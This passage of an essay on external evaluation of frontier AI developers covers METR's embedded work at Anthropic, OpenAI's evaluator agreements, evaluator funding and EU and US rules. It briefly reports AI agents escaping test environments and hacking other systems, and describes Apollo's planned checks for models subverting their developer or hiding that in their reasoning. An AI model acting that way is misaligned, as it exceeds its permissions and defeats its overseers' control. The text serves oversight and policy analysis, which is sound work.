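The six also have to stay separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects secrets but worsens METR's staff shortage, because METR can't move people freely between developers. Assigning six people to each of four developers would take up 24 of its 35 employees.

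Accenture, a consulting firm, could supply far more people. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

If the two companies spend the money evenly, they will put in $400 million a year. At the $150 an hour assumed in the budget for one model, that would pay for nearly 1,300 full-time evaluators. Some of the money will presumably go on computing, software and training, leaving enough for fewer evaluators. An expected investment is also weaker than a binding promise. Even so, Anthropic's share alone would be about 1% of what it now spends on research and development, and a large part of it could go to outsiders, who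 barely appear in its accounts today.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would host evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approves of all four choices but points out that none gets the employee-level access Altman promised. Each assessor works on an agreed question, and OpenAI provides the material needed for it, such as checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

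The agreed questions are still demanding. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and would set its own priorities within that run. The assessment would not cover failures in other runs, which an evaluator with an employee's access could investigate.

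Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. The work may well improve OpenAI's models, but it gives the public less of a check on the company than the other assessments do.

Apollo has proposed unusually clear rules for what it will disclose. It will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its conclusions. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, OpenAI must formally confirm it before Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

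That last rule could matter a lot if, for example, an employee mentions that the company skipped a planned test and no document records it. Apollo could then publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, without revealing what. Anthropic's terms seem more generous here, since its staff may talk freely and METR needs no approval to publish. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the company's conditions unacceptable, but he welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

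### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR had published criticism of Anthropic before its team moved in. In May 2026 METR reviewed the company's February Risk Report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its model. METR thought the survey's sample, wording and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk.

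In an October 20 review about misaligned models, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. METR's reason was that the models were mostly not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it did not credit Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would reliably have detected a high risk, according to 春夏冬. If METR is right, this reason for reassurance will disappear as the models improve.

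Two publications followed on November 5. One was the assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

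The other publication was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

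According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the trend over the next year. The most disputed threshold condition is therefore whether AI progress has doubled in speed, and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle that because it includes values above and below 2. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal reading of the report and the policy, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

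Anthropic's public statement was firmer than the evidence supported. Its August report said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without an outside reader, the public would not have known about this difference between the two versions.

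Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence under a right to remove any non-public information. Its October terms give it a narrower right. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helps readers see where the gaps are, but other experts still can't rerun the analysis. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A second evaluator with the same access could also test METR's judgement without making the redacted information public.

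METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. It checked Anthropic's records and reasoning, but ran no tests of its own to see whether the benchmark scores it received were right.

### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. On independence, Gyges cites METR's own disclosures that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

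METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Gyges replies that tokens are worth money and are the main thing these companies sell. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed free model credits to get through the transcripts, so a developer could seriously hinder such an investigation by withdrawing the credits, even without censoring it.

Gyges also links some of the donations to METR to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which then gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits being unable to prove it. A donor's investment in Anthropic would be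 a good reason to want at least one evaluator with different funders, though it does not show that the donor influenced a finding.

Gyges is plainly right that six people, or even 35, cannot watch a company with thousands of employees. Automated monitoring and good sampling can help, as long as the six choose the samples. Bank supervisors don't watch every loan either, but they can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR has no such authority and can be asked to leave, which is why Gyges regards the comparison with bank supervision as deeply misleading.

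The essay appeared on September 16, a month before Anthropic published its terms. Those terms include a right to publish without approval, which answers part of the objection about authority. METR's record answers part of the objection about independence. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have written that a report failed to support its conclusion, or that the models had plausibly crossed a threshold when the company had told the public otherwise. We can't tell from the record whether METR softened anything, and the embedded team has not yet published a damaging finding about an imminent launch, which would be a harder test of both sides.

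### Paying for independence

Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how Accenture meets this standard. Anthropic is paying it directly for evaluation work, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group built around Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture can provide the staff that METR lacks, but it has more to lose by reporting faults openly. An evaluator at Faculty who found a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that colleagues at Accenture are trying to sell.

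The main ways to fund evaluators have different weaknesses.

| Who pays | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in cash | Anthropic and Accenture | Can grow quickly | The evaluator may soften its findings to keep the client |
| The developer, in free tokens | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Makes expensive tests possible | The developer can cut off the supply |
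| Donors | METR | No client to please | Limited money, and donors may have interests of their own |
| Government | AISI and CAISI | Can draw on public money and secret intelligence | Budgets and access depend on politics |
| A pooled fund | None yet | No single developer controls the money | Someone has to run the fund fairly |

Anthropic says a pooled fund or government should pay for embedded evaluation in the long run. Neither source exists for this purpose, so Anthropic pays Accenture itself and is discussing trials in which non-profits such as METR would use their own money. It has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

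A pooled fund would not need much from each company. If every developer paid 0.1% of its research and development spending, Anthropic would contribute about $19 million a year at its spending rate in the first half of 2026. That is more than METR received through the Audacious Project. US banking offers a precedent, since fees charged to national banks fund their main federal supervisor.

Who chooses the evaluator matters just as much. If a developer paid into a fund but could still pick the evaluator for each job, the evaluator would have the same reason to please the developer. The fund could instead assign evaluators, rotate them every few years, and guarantee payment whatever they find. The drawback of rotation is that a new team would spend its first weeks learning how the company works.

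More money would not fix evaluators' methods either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests a model without the scaffold that customers use may also miss what the model can do with it, so two well-funded teams could score the same agent very differently.

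### What European law asks for

A law can give evaluators the access that a contract leaves to a developer's discretion, but most of the new laws are about disclosure. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on resources. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but it does not specify how many people or days this work takes.

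The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) fills in some of the detail. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, so a team testing whether a model can help with biological weapons needs biologists as well as engineers. Teams should have enough computing for long and repeated runs, engineering support to find bugs in the tests, and suitable access to the model. They should have enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example that may suit most risks and methods. Senior management has to check whether the people responsible for managing risk get adequate staff, money and computing.

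Few outside testers have recently had 20 days. A shorter period does not automatically break the code, because 20 days is an example and a developer can argue that less was adequate for a particular test. But a company that allows three days, as Anthropic did for AISI with Opus 4.6, has to explain why that was enough.

Under the code, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Because METR is so small, the second exception could apply often. Developers would then not have to use outside evaluators when they are scarce, which would leave little demand to support new ones.

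Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Companies that did not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. The code also gives the European Commission a standard for judging whether a developer's testing was serious.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, and 3% of that is nearly $1 billion. If skimping on a $5.4 million evaluation raised the chance of such a fine by even one percentage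 point, the expected cost of fines would rise by nearly $10 million, which is more than the whole evaluation costs.

Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, European law would have more control over whether developers test a product than over how they run the tests.

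### American duties are mostly duties to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new leading model, a report that summarises the risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law also requires companies to tell the state about critical safety incidents and risks from internal use, and it protects employees who report dangers.

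SB 53 affects resources indirectly, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. If a company promised in its framework to give every outside evaluator 20 business days, that promise would become enforceable in California. Companies can use this to bind themselves, but the risk of a fine also gives them a reason to promise only "adequate time". The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is much less than a week's delay might cost a leading developer.

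New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them, but the Act does not set a minimum budget, team size or testing period.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and says the companies that signed pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's arrangement with six METR employees would satisfy that wording, and so would OpenAI's four narrower agreements. OpenAI presents its agreements as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but worries that OpenAI is quietly replacing Altman's pledge with the Accord's easier one.

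| Rule | Does it bind developers? | What it asks about resources |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Evaluation and adversarial testing, with no set amount |
| EU code of practice | Only as a chosen way to show compliance with the Act | Skilled staff, computing, access and time, with 20 business days as an example |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Nothing directly, but it can enforce a developer's own promises |
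| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No minimum |
| White House Accord | No, it is a pledge | A partnership with outside evaluators |

Disclosure can still lead to more testing. If every developer had to publish how many days it gave its evaluators, customers, journalists and insurers could compare developers, and a company that allowed three days would look bad beside one that allowed 20. SB 53 does not require developers to publish that number.

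Congress could go further by passing a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, forbid developers to deploy advanced AI without taking part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Under such a law, evaluators would no longer have to depend on a company's goodwill.

Anthropic has circulated a milder draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic said that passage was imprecise and that it would rewrite it. Safety advocates consider the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety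 backlash* (October 2026).

There is a case for not requiring licences while there are so few evaluators, since a slow licensing system could exclude capable newcomers. But without licences, a developer could choose an assessor with little expertise. The standard for blocking a model affects testing more directly. To prove that a catastrophe was imminent, officials would need strong evidence before launch, and much of it would be inside the company. A developer that tested less would leave them with less to show a judge. If the developer had the burden of proof instead, weak testing would delay its launch.

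A government programme would also need a budget. If a thorough evaluation of one model costs $2.9 million, the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor in 2024 would have paid for three evaluations.
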